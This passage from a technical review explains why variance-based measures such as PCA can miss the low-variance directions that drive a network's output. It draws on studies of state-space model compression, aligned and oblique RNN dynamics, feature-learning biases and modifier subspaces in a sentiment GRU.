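| AAN (matching related papers) | 84 of 256 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
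| Pathfinder (are two points connected?) | 35 of 256 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95 of 192 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

On CIFAR10, the network that shrank to 93 states lost less than a point of accuracy and trained 1.5 times as fast as the full one. A network that had 93 states from the start trained 1.6 times as fast but was almost four points worse. The method did not help on the last three tasks, where even small networks do nearly as well as large ones, and the advantage on ListOps disappeared at 110 states.

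Cutting directions early in training is safe only if those that are unimportant at first stay unimportant. Chahine and colleagues proved that each training step changes the Hankel singular values by a limited amount, but they could not prove that the order of the values is preserved. In the runs they inspected, the order seldom changed after an initial period. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from starting with a large network and how much from the choice of what to cut. Separating the two would require a comparison with networks cut by variance.

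### Rare signals and averages

Suppose that activity along a direction is zero except on a fraction $p$ of time steps, when it equals $m$. Its mean is $pm$ and its mean square is $pm^2$, so the variance is

$$pm^2 - (pm)^2 = p(1-p)\,m^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 1$, the variance is 0.0099. If the main direction has variance 4, this is 0.25% of the total, the same share as state 2 in the example above. Activity that alternates between −0.0995 and 0.0995 has the same variance, but the rest of the network can respond to it very differently. For example, a later unit that responds only when activity exceeds 0.5 will respond every time the rare signal occurs but never to the alternating activity.

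Even when the network doesn't change, the variance share of a rare signal depends heavily on what the researcher records. If the jumps occur independently, a recording of 200 steps has a 13% chance of containing none, and the direction then has no variance. If the researcher instead arranges for the rare condition to occur half the time, the direction's variance rises to 0.25 and its share to almost 6%.

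Adding a measure of influence only partly solves the problem, because most such measures are also averages. Two methods for compressing Mamba-2, a family of language models with a recurrent state, differ in when they take the average. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) multiplies each state coordinate's squared activity by its squared readout weight at every step, then averages the products. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) averages writing to the state and reading from it separately, then combines the averages. The order matters when weights change from step to step. Suppose a coordinate has activity 1 and readout weight 10 on the same 1% of steps, and both are zero otherwise. With both squared, the average of the products is 1 but the product of the averages is 0.01, so averaging separately would hide most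 of this coordinate's effect. However, the method of Shang and colleagues can pick out mixtures of coordinates, which the scores in *GHOST* cannot.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, tested how well a fixed ranking of state coordinates works in trained selective state-space language models. Each channel's output is an exact sum of contributions from its state coordinates, so one can compute the error from dropping any subset. For 1,024-token passages of prose, code or technical text, Bhattacharya kept half of the coordinates, ranked either by their average contributions across other passages or by their contributions in the passage itself. At the most affected layer of each model, the fixed ranking based on averages produced about twice as much error as the ranking based on the passage itself.

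Part of that gap arises because the second method chose coordinates for the same passage on which it was scored. The chosen sets differed more between kinds of text than within one kind in all 368 layers of the eight models, although the difference between kinds was typically only 1.15 to 1.32 times the difference within one. Some coordinates that look dispensable on average therefore matter more in particular kinds of text. Most of the effect disappeared when Bhattacharya replaced the write weights, which normally change with each token, with their averages.

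### A switch that multiplies the input

Weights that change with the input or the state amount to multiplication, which a linear analysis can miss completely. Let $x$ be a running total, $u$ the input and $s$ a switch held in another direction of the hidden state:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + (1-2s)\,u(t)$$

With $s = 0$ the network adds each input to the total, and with $s = 1$ it subtracts it. After five inputs of 1, the total has risen by 5 in the first case and fallen by 5 in the second. (Negation has a similar effect in networks that judge reviews.) The first derivatives are

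$$\frac{\partial x(t+1)}{\partial s} = -2u(t), \qquad \frac{\partial x(t+1)}{\partial u} = 1-2s$$

Researchers usually linearise a network around a fixed point with the input at zero. There the derivative with respect to $s$ is zero, so the recurrent Jacobian contains no connection from the switch to the total. If the output is $x$, the observability Gramian is zero along $s$ and so is the corresponding Hankel singular value, however large the variance of $s$. Balanced truncation of this linearised network would remove the switch first. (For a perfect running total the infinite sums in the Gramians diverge. A small leak or a finite number of steps fixes that, but does not restore the missing connection.)

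Some nonlinear methods also miss the switch. Corbin and Kramer replace the Gramians with energy functions that need no linear approximation, but their observability energy is the total squared output from a starting state with zero input, and without input the switch has nothing to reverse. Their theorem also requires every direction to be observable in the linearised system, which rules out this example. Other methods handle products of state and input explicitly, but Otto and colleagues report that these methods lose accuracy away from the equilibrium and are very hard to compute for systems with 100,000 or more variables. The computational difficulty hardly matters for a network of a few hundred units.

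The switch does appear in measurements made while the network is receiving input. One such measurement compares input Jacobians between states, since the derivative with respect to $u$ is 1 when $s = 0$ and −1 when $s = 1$. Another takes the derivative with respect to $s$ over many typical inputs. Its average is zero if $u$ is distributed symmetrically about zero, but the average of its square is $4\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]$, or 4 for inputs with unit variance. Otto and colleagues use such squares in their method. They compute the gradient of the next several outputs with respect to the state, average its outer product over recorded trajectories, and balance the resulting matrix against the state covariance in the same way as $P$ and $Q$. In power-grid models, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems*, likewise obtained higher accuracy from covariances computed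 around the operating region than from balanced truncation of a linearised model.

Rare use can still push the switch down the ranking. If $s$ equals 1 on 1% of steps and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.0099, and multiplying by a squared sensitivity of 4 gives a score of about 0.04. A running total with variance 4 and sensitivity 1 scores 4, a hundred times as much. A switch that stays on for many steps would score higher over a longer horizon, because its effects accumulate. Otto and colleagues also derive their error bound for normally distributed states, and a direction whose value is almost always 0 and occasionally 1 is far from normally distributed.

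### Evidence from trained networks

The gains in these examples are hand-picked. The examples show that a direction with 0.25% of the variance can dominate the output and that a linear analysis at rest can assign an essential switch a score of zero, but not that training produces such directions. If state 2 had a readout gain of 0.01 instead of 5, it would supply less than 0.01% of the output variance, and dropping it would barely change the output. Only measurements on trained networks can show which case applies.

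*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) reports such measurements for a feedforward network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has four hidden layers of 256 units, or 1,024 directions in total. Reaching 99.99% of each quantity required 998 directions for activity variance, 661 for the sensitivity of the output, and 277 for the two combined. Most of the mismatch is the opposite of state 2's, because many directions vary without affecting the output much. In the last layer, 248 directions had appreciable variance but only 10 affected the output, the most that ten output units allow. A new network with narrower layers, totalling 277 hidden units, reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the original. Because it was a new network, its accuracy does not test whether the researchers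 had identified the right directions in the original.

Shang and colleagues examined five versions of Mamba-2, a recurrent model, with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In a typical part of the state, a single direction held 87–93% of the energy, or mean squared activity. This direction lay close to the average of what the model writes into the state, and they interpret it as a running mean that carries little specific content. They did not subtract the average state, so energy here differs from variance. Subtracting it would probably reduce the activity along this direction considerably, so PCA on the same data might show activity spread more evenly across directions.

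They then halved the state with balanced truncation. Perplexity rose by 0.8 points on average, or by 0.3 when some layers could keep more directions than others, compared with 1.6 using the scores from *GHOST*. The gain over *GHOST* came mainly from allowing mixtures of coordinates and dividing the budget unevenly between layers, rather than from including the readout. Keeping the coordinates with the most energy, and ignoring the readout, did about as well as *GHOST*, with perplexities of 28.2 and 28.4 for the smallest model and 11.7 for both methods in the largest. Among methods that allow mixtures, considering both writing to the state and reading from it helped most under stronger compression, while considering only one could come close at half size.

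The clearest evidence that directions outside the leading one matter comes from memory for specific facts. Shang and colleagues cut the state to a quarter of its size and asked the models to recall a five-digit number from earlier in the text. With equal cuts in every layer, the models kept about 5% of their original recall. With the same total number of directions but cuts based on the Hankel singular values, they kept 77%. Recall depended mostly on three layers in each model, where the singular values fall off unusually slowly and many directions beyond the first are needed. Perplexity barely reflected this difference. In the smallest model, two ways of dividing the same total number of directions among the layers differed by 2% in perplexity and sixfold in recall.

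## Training experiments in which the largest activity is not the output

In the two-state example, a large readout gain let a weakly active direction supply most of the output. To test whether trained networks behave the same way, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks from either small or large initial readout weights, then compared the readout with the principal components of the activity. Small initial weights led to what they call aligned dynamics, in which the readout points along the largest components. Large initial weights led to oblique dynamics, in which the readout is almost at right angles to those components. Intermediate cases also exist.

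### Readout size, activity size and correlation

The argument begins with an identity. For a single output, leaving out the constant $b$,

$$y_t = w^\top h_t = \rho_t\,\|w\|\,\|h_t\|$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the correlation $\rho_t$ is the cosine of the angle between the readout and the hidden state. The task fixes $y_t$, so if the length of the hidden state stays about the same, a longer readout must have a smaller correlation.

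In a network of 512 units, each with an activity of about 1, the hidden state has length $\sqrt{512}$, or about 22.6. The small readouts had an initial length of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. At that length, an output of 1 requires a correlation of 1 between the readout and the hidden state. The large readouts had length 1, which lowers the required correlation to 0.044, about the correlation between two random directions in 512 dimensions. With a correlation of 0.5, a large readout would produce an output of 11 instead of 1, so the network has to keep most of its activity away from the readout direction.

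Activity could shrink instead. If each unit had an activity of 0.044, the hidden state would have length 1, and a large readout could produce the right output at full correlation. Schuessler and colleagues found solutions with small changes in activity when they trained networks to produce a sine wave without noise, but they were fragile.

One kind appeared in networks whose activity died away before training. A network can sustain an oscillation or a constant state on its own only if its recurrent weights have an eigenvalue above 1. In a simplified network with rank-one weights and the tanh function, this eigenvalue is about $1+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical activity of a unit. For $\sigma = 0.044$ it is 1.002, barely above the threshold. Moderate noise added after training destroyed the oscillation in the sine-wave network.

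The other kind of solution appeared in networks that were chaotic before training. Their units were already strongly active, and training changed this activity only slightly to make the output match its targets. The networks remained chaotic, so small disturbances grew and the output stopped following the sine wave as soon as the training interval ended. Schuessler and colleagues call this solution "lazy", after a similar regime in feedforward networks.

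Noise during training removed both kinds. Output fluctuations are largest just above the threshold at which self-sustained activity first appears, so reducing the output error moves the eigenvalue well past that threshold. The activity then grows, and it has to become less aligned with the readout or the output would be too large. In a 1,024-unit network trained to hold an output of 1 or −1, the typical activity of a unit after training was about 0.7 and the correlation was about 0.05. The claim that stability keeps activity large therefore depends on training with noise. Networks with small readouts became aligned whether or not they were trained with noise.

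### The cycling task

The clearest comparison is between two 256-unit networks trained to move a pair of outputs around a circle. A pulse at the start of each trial set the direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. Training changed only the recurrent weights, so the readouts kept their initial sizes.

| | Small readout (aligned) | Large readout (oblique) |
|---|---|---|
| PCs that hold 90% of activity variance | 4 | 5 |
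| $R^2$ of the output rebuilt from two PCs | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| PCs needed for an $R^2$ of 0.9 | 2 or fewer | 8 |

$R^2$ is the share of the output's variance that a linear reconstruction recovers. The regression could choose new weights for the retained components, so an $R^2$ of 0.005 means that the first two components contain almost no linear information about the output. This is a stronger result than a mismatch with the original readout. How well the components reconstruct the output is hard to infer from the explained-variance counts, since five components capture 90% of the oblique network's variance but a good reconstruction needs three more.

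In the aligned network, activity in the leading two components rotates one way for clockwise trials and the other way for anticlockwise trials, as the outputs do. In the oblique network, it rotates the same way on both kinds of trial, and the opposite rotations that the outputs require appear only when smaller components are included. The task comes from an experiment on monkeys in which the leading components of motor cortex activity behaved similarly. Some oblique networks also have strong oscillations in their first components at frequencies absent from the output.

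This contrast depends on which components are plotted. Schuessler and colleagues found that the aligned network's activity also rotates the same way on both kinds of trial when plotted on components 1 and 3. Finding such a rotation in some pair of components is therefore not enough to call a network oblique.

### Five tasks and the persistence of readout size

Schuessler and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks from neuroscience:

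- the cycling task;
- a memory task in which each of three outputs holds the sign of its latest input pulse;
- a decision task in which a context signal determines which input matters;
- a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay;
- a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input.

For each task they trained five networks of 512 units with small initial readouts and five with large ones, this time letting all the weights change. Large initial readouts again led to small correlations, and small ones to large correlations. Networks with large readouts needed somewhat more components to reach 90% of the activity variance, but many more to reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 for the output.

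Initial readout size had a lasting effect, although training could have enlarged the small readouts or shrunk the large ones. The small readouts grew but stayed much smaller than the others. In their reply to reviewers, Schuessler and colleagues explain that changing the recurrent weights is enough to solve the tasks. They also trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the updates and thereby shifts learning towards the recurrent weights. With a small readout, plain gradient descent would mainly adjust the readout, and it often fails. The link between initial readout size and the final regime therefore depends partly on the training algorithm. Some differences between the regimes were also weaker in networks that began with weak recurrent weights.

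Standard software libraries initialise networks with large readouts by default. If this account is right, small recurrent networks trained on such tasks with noise should often be oblique unless the researcher changes the default. Without noise, they may reach one of the fragile solutions. Because the researchers set the readout size and held the task fixed, the experiments show that readout size can cause the dissociation. They do not show how often large practical networks, with many layers and different training methods, are oblique.

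### Differences between networks that solve the same task

To see where an oblique network's output can come from, Schuessler and colleagues split the hidden state into a part along the leading components and a remainder:

$$y = \|w\|\,\big(\rho_{\text{lead}}\|h_{\text{lead}}\| + \rho_{\text{trail}}\|h_{\text{trail}}\|\big)$$

Suppose the readout has length 1, the leading part has length 20 and the remainder has length 1. An output of 1 can then come from a correlation of 0.05 with the leading part, a correlation of 1 with the remainder, or a mixture of contributions from both. If the readout instead has length 0.05, the remainder can contribute at most 0.05, so an aligned network has to produce its output with its largest activity.

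In some oblique solutions, the leading components can therefore still generate the output, through a slight tilt towards the readout. In others, the remaining activity generates it, and the task places few constraints on the leading activity.

Training several networks on the same task reveals that freedom. Three aligned networks trained on the cycling task had nearly the same trajectories apart from a rotation, while the trajectories of three oblique networks differed visibly. Across all five tasks, a measure of dissimilarity that ignores rotations was higher for oblique networks. The gap was largest on the three-output memory task, although the plots for that task showed no obvious qualitative difference between networks, only noisier activity in the oblique ones.

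Schuessler and colleagues suggest that the variety arises early in training. When a network has a large readout, training first produces a small, fragile solution that depends strongly on the random initial weights, and some of that solution's features may remain as it becomes more robust. They did not analyse this process in detail.

### Pushes along the readout and along the leading components

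The perturbation experiments suggest that an oblique network would not work without its leading components, even if they contribute little to the output. Schuessler and colleagues shifted the hidden state once, either along the readout or along the leading components, and then let the network run. In the cycling task they measured the error only after the immediate jump had passed.

The aligned network was almost equally sensitive to pushes along the readout and along the first component. In the oblique network, a push along the readout made the output jump, but it later returned to almost the same course. A push of equal size along the first component caused a lasting shift in the timing of the oscillation. Across the five tasks, pushes along the readout caused much smaller later errors in oblique networks than pushes along the leading components did.

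A direction's influence can therefore depend on how long one waits before measuring it. In the oblique cycling network, the leading components sustain the oscillation, but smaller components are needed to turn it into the required output. Keeping only the leading components would therefore preserve much of the oscillation but lose the output. The activity that drives the output would be lost if only the readout direction were kept.

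A large readout also amplifies any noise along its own direction. With enough training, the recurrent weights develop negative feedback that reduces this noise. For a linear network that starts with no recurrent weights, Schuessler and colleagues derived how the feedback strength $\lambda$ and the variance of the output noise change with the number of training steps $\tau$:

$$\lambda(\tau) = 1 - \big(1 + 3\eta\sigma^2\tau\big)^{1/3}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda(\tau)}$$

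Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ is the output variance before any feedback develops. Halving the variance requires $3\eta\sigma^2\tau = 7$, while reducing it to a quarter requires a value of 63, which takes nine times as many steps. The average output reaches its target long before this, so training that stops at that point can miss most of the noise reduction.

In the nonlinear networks, Schuessler and colleagues subtracted the average activity for each trial type and compared the remaining fluctuations along different directions. For all five tasks, fluctuations along the readout were weaker than those along random directions in the oblique networks, and stronger in the aligned networks. Wan and Rosenbaum showed that strong negative feedback can make activity in untrained networks vary unusually little along a direction. In the oblique networks, training produced such feedback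 along the direction that determines the output. PCA on these fluctuations would tend to rank that direction low because the network stabilises it.

### Comparison with neural recordings

To look for the two regimes in animals, Schuessler and colleagues analysed neural recordings from monkeys. For ordinary movements, nobody knows the readout from brain to muscle, so the team estimated one by regressing hand or finger velocity on neural activity. In brain-computer interface experiments, where neural activity moves a cursor, the experimenters choose the readout. The last column below gives the number of PCs needed to reconstruct the movement divided by the number needed to capture 90% of the activity variance.

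| Recordings | Correlation | Ratio of PC counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling by hand, two monkeys | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reaching to targets and through mazes | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Brain-computer interface | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest data sets |

The order fits the theory, but a reviewer pointed out that the brain-computer interface result follows partly from the experimenters' choice of readouts along the largest components. The other recordings also have ratios below 1, while the oblique cycling network has a ratio of 8 to 5, or 1.6. Correlations are hard to compare too, because they tend to fall as the number of recorded neurons rises. Schuessler and colleagues therefore rank the data sets by alignment and do not assign them to either regime. The recordings are much weaker evidence for two distinct regimes than the simulations are.

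### Energy costs, noise and harder tasks

Readout size is not the only possible cause. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) fixed the readout at length 1 and varied the relative penalties on activity and weights. They had to fix the readout because a network could otherwise reduce its activity without limit by enlarging the readout and shrinking the input weights. Their simplest network receives a brief pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a delay $\tau$.

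When training penalizes large weights, the best solution holds the value along one slowly decaying direction, which the input and readout share. When training penalizes activity, the solution is closer to a chain, in which a tiny signal grows as it passes from one direction to the next and reaches the readout direction at the right moment. The last steps contain most of the variance, so the activity looks low-dimensional even as the rank of the weights increases. Changing the early steps has a large effect on the final output, even though they contain very little variance.

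This follows from a short calculation. Let $x(t)$ be the hidden state per unit of input and $q(t)$ the gradient of the final output with respect to the state at time $t$. In a linear network without noise, their product is the final output per unit of input. The task requires this to be 1, so at every moment of the delay

$$q(t)^\top x(t) = 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|q(t)\| \ge \frac{1}{\|x(t)\|}$$

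If the state has length 0.01 halfway through the delay, a push of 0.01 in the most sensitive direction changes the final output by at least 1, which is as much as the signal. Summing over the delay gives $E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$, where $E_x$ is the total squared length of the state and $E_q$ is the total squared length of the gradient. A network that reduces its activity therefore becomes more sensitive to noise. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised this sensitivity, activity outside the readout direction grew, and the number of dimensions it occupied rose along with the rank of the weights. Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off, although the exact inequality does not apply to them.

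Noise can also change the readout weights. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) studied linear networks that keep a fading running total. Halving the readout weights and doubling the input weights leaves the average output unchanged but cuts the variance of the output noise to a quarter. Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent therefore shrinks the readout towards zero while the input weights keep growing. By the identity above, a smaller readout favours alignment. In Schuessler and colleagues' experiments, however, large readouts stayed large despite the noise. The two studies used different networks and training algorithms, so whether noise leads to oblique dynamics depends on how freely the readout can shrink.

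Vastola and Rajan also considered noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose two directions receive the same signal and hold it equally long, but the noise has variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The readout that minimises output noise gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. PCA on single trials would rank the first direction higher because its noise adds more variance, even though the second is more useful for reconstructing the output.

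The task can also affect where the readouts point. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks of 150 units that imitate a random process with two to five hidden states. The more hidden states there were, the less the readouts pointed along the main plane of activity. With three networks for each number of states, this is modest evidence that readouts can move away from the main activity as a task requires finer distinctions.

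### Easy and hard features in a feedforward network

A related experiment used a feedforward network, so it applies to recurrent networks only by analogy. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

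In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then used linear regression to predict the activity of the units in the last hidden layer from each feature, and calculated how much of the total variance each prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the first two PCs shows two clusters that correspond to the values of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one.

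With only the layer's two leading components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. Removing the top components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues added more easy features to the task, the hard feature moved into still smaller components.

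They also checked that the small signal affected the output. For each feature, they computed the difference between the network's typical activity with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer for the chosen feature, and it left the answer for the other feature unchanged unless the push along the hard feature was extremely large. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push than reversing the answer for the other. The low-variance signal was therefore at least as important to the hard feature's output as the high-variance signal was to the other feature's output, and the output was more sensitive to the low-variance signal.

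### Learning order and multiple codes

The imbalance arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. The easy feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

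The other reason is that there are several ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods involve different intermediate results, and a network may use a mixture of methods. A regression on the final answer alone misses activity that represents the intermediate results. To capture that activity, the researchers gave the regression a separate label for each of the 16 possible combinations of the four inputs.

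Neither explanation accounted for the whole gap by itself. When both features were trained together, the gap remained large even with all 16 combinations in the regression. When the network learned the hard feature first and the regression included all the combinations, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed. Part of the hard feature's apparent weakness therefore comes from how it was measured, since its computation uses more activity than the final answer explains. The two-component summary still loses the hard feature, however.

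Lampinen and colleagues also found that features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference arises because a signal of fixed size that is present in a fraction $p$ of examples has variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. Lower variance alone is therefore not evidence that the network represents a rare feature with a smaller signal.

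The bias towards easy features appeared with several training algorithms and was stronger in deeper networks. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, showed similar patterns. However, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could produce a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. In one image task, networks with connections that skip layers devoted more variance to shape than to colour, even though they learned colour first. These were small networks trained on artificial data, which makes the causes easier to isolate, but the bias may be stronger or weaker in networks trained for practical use.

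### What carries over to recurrent networks

The lesson about PCA applies directly to recurrent networks, but it is less certain that the causes do. Lampinen and colleagues did not test whether features learned early also dominate the hidden state of a recurrent network. The stability argument of Schuessler and colleagues does not apply to feedforward networks, where large readouts lead to lazy solutions, because these solutions do not have to remain stable over repeated passes through the same weights.

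Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 article that their last hidden layer feeds only two outputs, so all but two of its dimensions must be irrelevant to behaviour. Those two need not be principal components, which is why keeping only the first two components can fail to preserve behaviour. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the number of outputs doesn't limit how many dimensions matter, because activity in the readout's null space can still affect later outputs.

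## Directions that switch how a network processes its inputs

Activity along a direction can also change how much the next inputs affect the output, even if it barely moves the output by itself. The multiplicative switch described earlier was built to do this. In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found such switches in a trained network, in directions that its two leading principal components did not capture.

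### What a running total leaves out

The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) trained to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews. A plot of its activity along the top two PCs shows the line attractor that stores the running total of sentiment, and the path the network's state takes along it as the network reads a review.

However, a running total does not depend on word order. "This was not good, it was bad" and "this was not bad, it was good" contain the same words, so they would get the same total. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words in the test reviews, the network's accuracy dropped by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word. The network was therefore using word order, and movement along the line attractor could not explain how.

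### A toy language

To find out, they first trained networks on an artificial language with known rules. Its five ordinary words are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and stand for words like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". It also has two modifiers. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. Each review was a random sequence of 50 words, and the network had to output the running total after every word. For "good not bad the awesome", the correct totals are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0.

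The trained network again had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while modifiers pushed it off. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not", and during that time the same word had a different effect on the output. A single product approximates this effect:

$$w^\top J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}})\, x$$

Here $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after the modifier and $x$ is the next word. The modifier affects this product only through the state at which we compute the input Jacobian. On average, the product gave about 92% of the full network's change in output.

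The recurrent Jacobian explains why the two modifiers' effects last for different lengths of time. Besides the eigenvalue near 1 that preserves the running total, it has one that makes displacements vanish almost at once and a complex pair that makes them oscillate as they fade. "Extremely" mainly excites the fast-decaying mode, and "not" mainly excites the oscillating pair. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the fast-decaying mode from the state after "extremely", the modifier no longer affected "bad". Removing the oscillating pair likewise stopped "not" from affecting "bad", even when neutral words came between them.

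### Searching for modifiers in real reviews

Real reviews come without a list of modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. They placed the GRU at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, fed it one word, and computed the change in the input Jacobian:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$$

For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured the size of the change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distribution had a long tail of large values, and they kept every word with a norm above 0.1. This threshold is arbitrary, but they report that the results are not very sensitive to it. The selected words include "not", "never" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

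The search ranks words by how much they change the network's response to the words that follow. A word that moves the state only a short distance can still rank high if the input Jacobian changes quickly in that direction.

The norm measures the size of the change a word causes, but not how that change affects the output. The quantity $w^\top \Delta J^{\text{inp}} x$ measures the change in the effect of a following word $x$ on the output. For 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words, this quantity was close to zero after "the". "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" shifted positive words in the negative direction and negative words in the positive direction.

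### The modifier subspace

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then ran PCA on only the states that the modifier words produced, keeping the resulting directions at right angles to the line attractor. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. They call the plane spanned by these components the modifier subspace. Negators lie in one part of it and intensifiers in another.

The 96.2% is a share of the variance among modifier states. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report the plane's share of the network's overall activity variance. They say only that the excursions go outside the top two PCs of ordinary activity, so the third or fourth component might capture some of them.

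Activity in the plane fades with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second (a token here is roughly a word). If the decay is exponential, about 10% of a push along the slower direction remains after ten tokens and about 1% after twenty. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that modifier effects last for tens of tokens, which seems long given these averages, although the time constants vary between words.

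The two components affect most words similarly, but not all. For example, the effect of "stars" depends strongly on the first component and hardly on the second. "Zero" and "five", which matter in phrases like "zero stars", move the state only along the first component, so it is less surprising that they are on the list of modifiers.

PCA therefore found the plane easily once it had the right data, so the choice of states was part of the problem with the original plot. Modifiers are rare, and using only the states that follow them increases their share of the data. Starting every word from the same point on the line also removes differences in the running total, which account for much of the variance in an ordinary recording.

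A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one word in fifty is a modifier. Half of the modifiers push the state by 1 along some direction, half push it by 1 the opposite way, and each push decays with a time constant of 4.3 words. Over a whole recording, the variance along this direction is about 0.05, so if the running total has a variance of 25, the modifier direction accounts for 0.2% of the variance. Among states recorded just after a modifier, all starting from the same total, it accounts for 100%.

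The changes in the input Jacobian also have a simple form:

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big(m_p^\top (h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)\big) A_p$$

Each $m_p$ is a fixed direction, and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. One term captures 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two capture 96%, and three capture 98%. The formula multiplies activity along $m_p$ by the next input, as the simple switch did. As the state returns to the line, $m_p^\top(h-h^*)$ shrinks, so the modifier's effect fades.

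### Projecting the subspace out

To test whether the network needs these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the hidden state at every step, replacing $h$ with $h - MM^\top h$, where the columns of $M$ are the modifier directions. They used three modifier components for this test instead of two.

The researchers first tested the effect of removing three modifier directions on three versions of a short review, one plain, one with "not" and "don't", and one with "extremely" and "definitely". The modifiers lost their effect, but the network still added up the sentiment of the ordinary words. Over the whole test set, removing these directions lowered accuracy by about as much as shuffling the words did, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect. Modifier components beyond the third seemed to contribute little to accuracy.

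The random control is imperfect because the random directions may hold less activity variance than the modifier directions. The network has about 200 hidden dimensions or more, so three random directions hold, on average, about 1.5% of the variance or less. Such a mismatch could account for part of the difference in effect, and a stricter control would remove other directions with the same variance as the modifier directions. Still, general damage would probably also have disturbed the plain review, and removing the modifier directions did not.

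The network also uses the modifier subspace at the start of each review. Training placed the initial state far from the line attractor, at a position that has about the same effect as "extremely", so the first words count for more than words in the middle. Projecting only this initial state out of the two-dimensional plane lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23 on the training set (1,150 reviews). Projecting out a random plane made no difference. The loss is small, but the intervention changes only one state per review, and most of that state's effect would have faded within ten or twenty words.

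Words at the end of a review also count for more, for a different reason. A sentiment word initially moves the output further than its lasting effect, and the excess fades over about 50 tokens, so some of it remains if the review ends sooner. Two modes of the recurrent Jacobian, with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens, produce most of this excess. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to every review to let the excess fade, the network got 20 more test reviews and 1,000 more training reviews wrong, which lowered accuracy by 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points.

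### Adding modifiers to a word-count model

If decaying modifiers are what the network gains from word order, adding them to a bag-of-words model should close most of the gap in accuracy. In the simplest such model, the score of a review is

$$\sum_t \beta_t\Big(1 + \sum_m \alpha_m e^{-s_{m,t}/\tau_m}\Big) + b$$

where $\beta_t$ is the weight of the word at position $t$ and $s_{m,t}$ is the number of words since modifier $m$ (which contributes only after it has occurred). Each of 400 modifiers has its own strength $\alpha_m$ and time constant $\tau_m$. More flexible versions learn separate word weights for use after modifiers, and others add special treatment for the beginning and end of the review. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Yelp reviews and for film reviews from IMDB.

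| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With start and end effects, separate weights | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| With modifiers, same word weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers, separate word weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifiers, start and end effects, separate weights | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM (another gated network) | 95.05 | 91.59 |
| Ungated recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |

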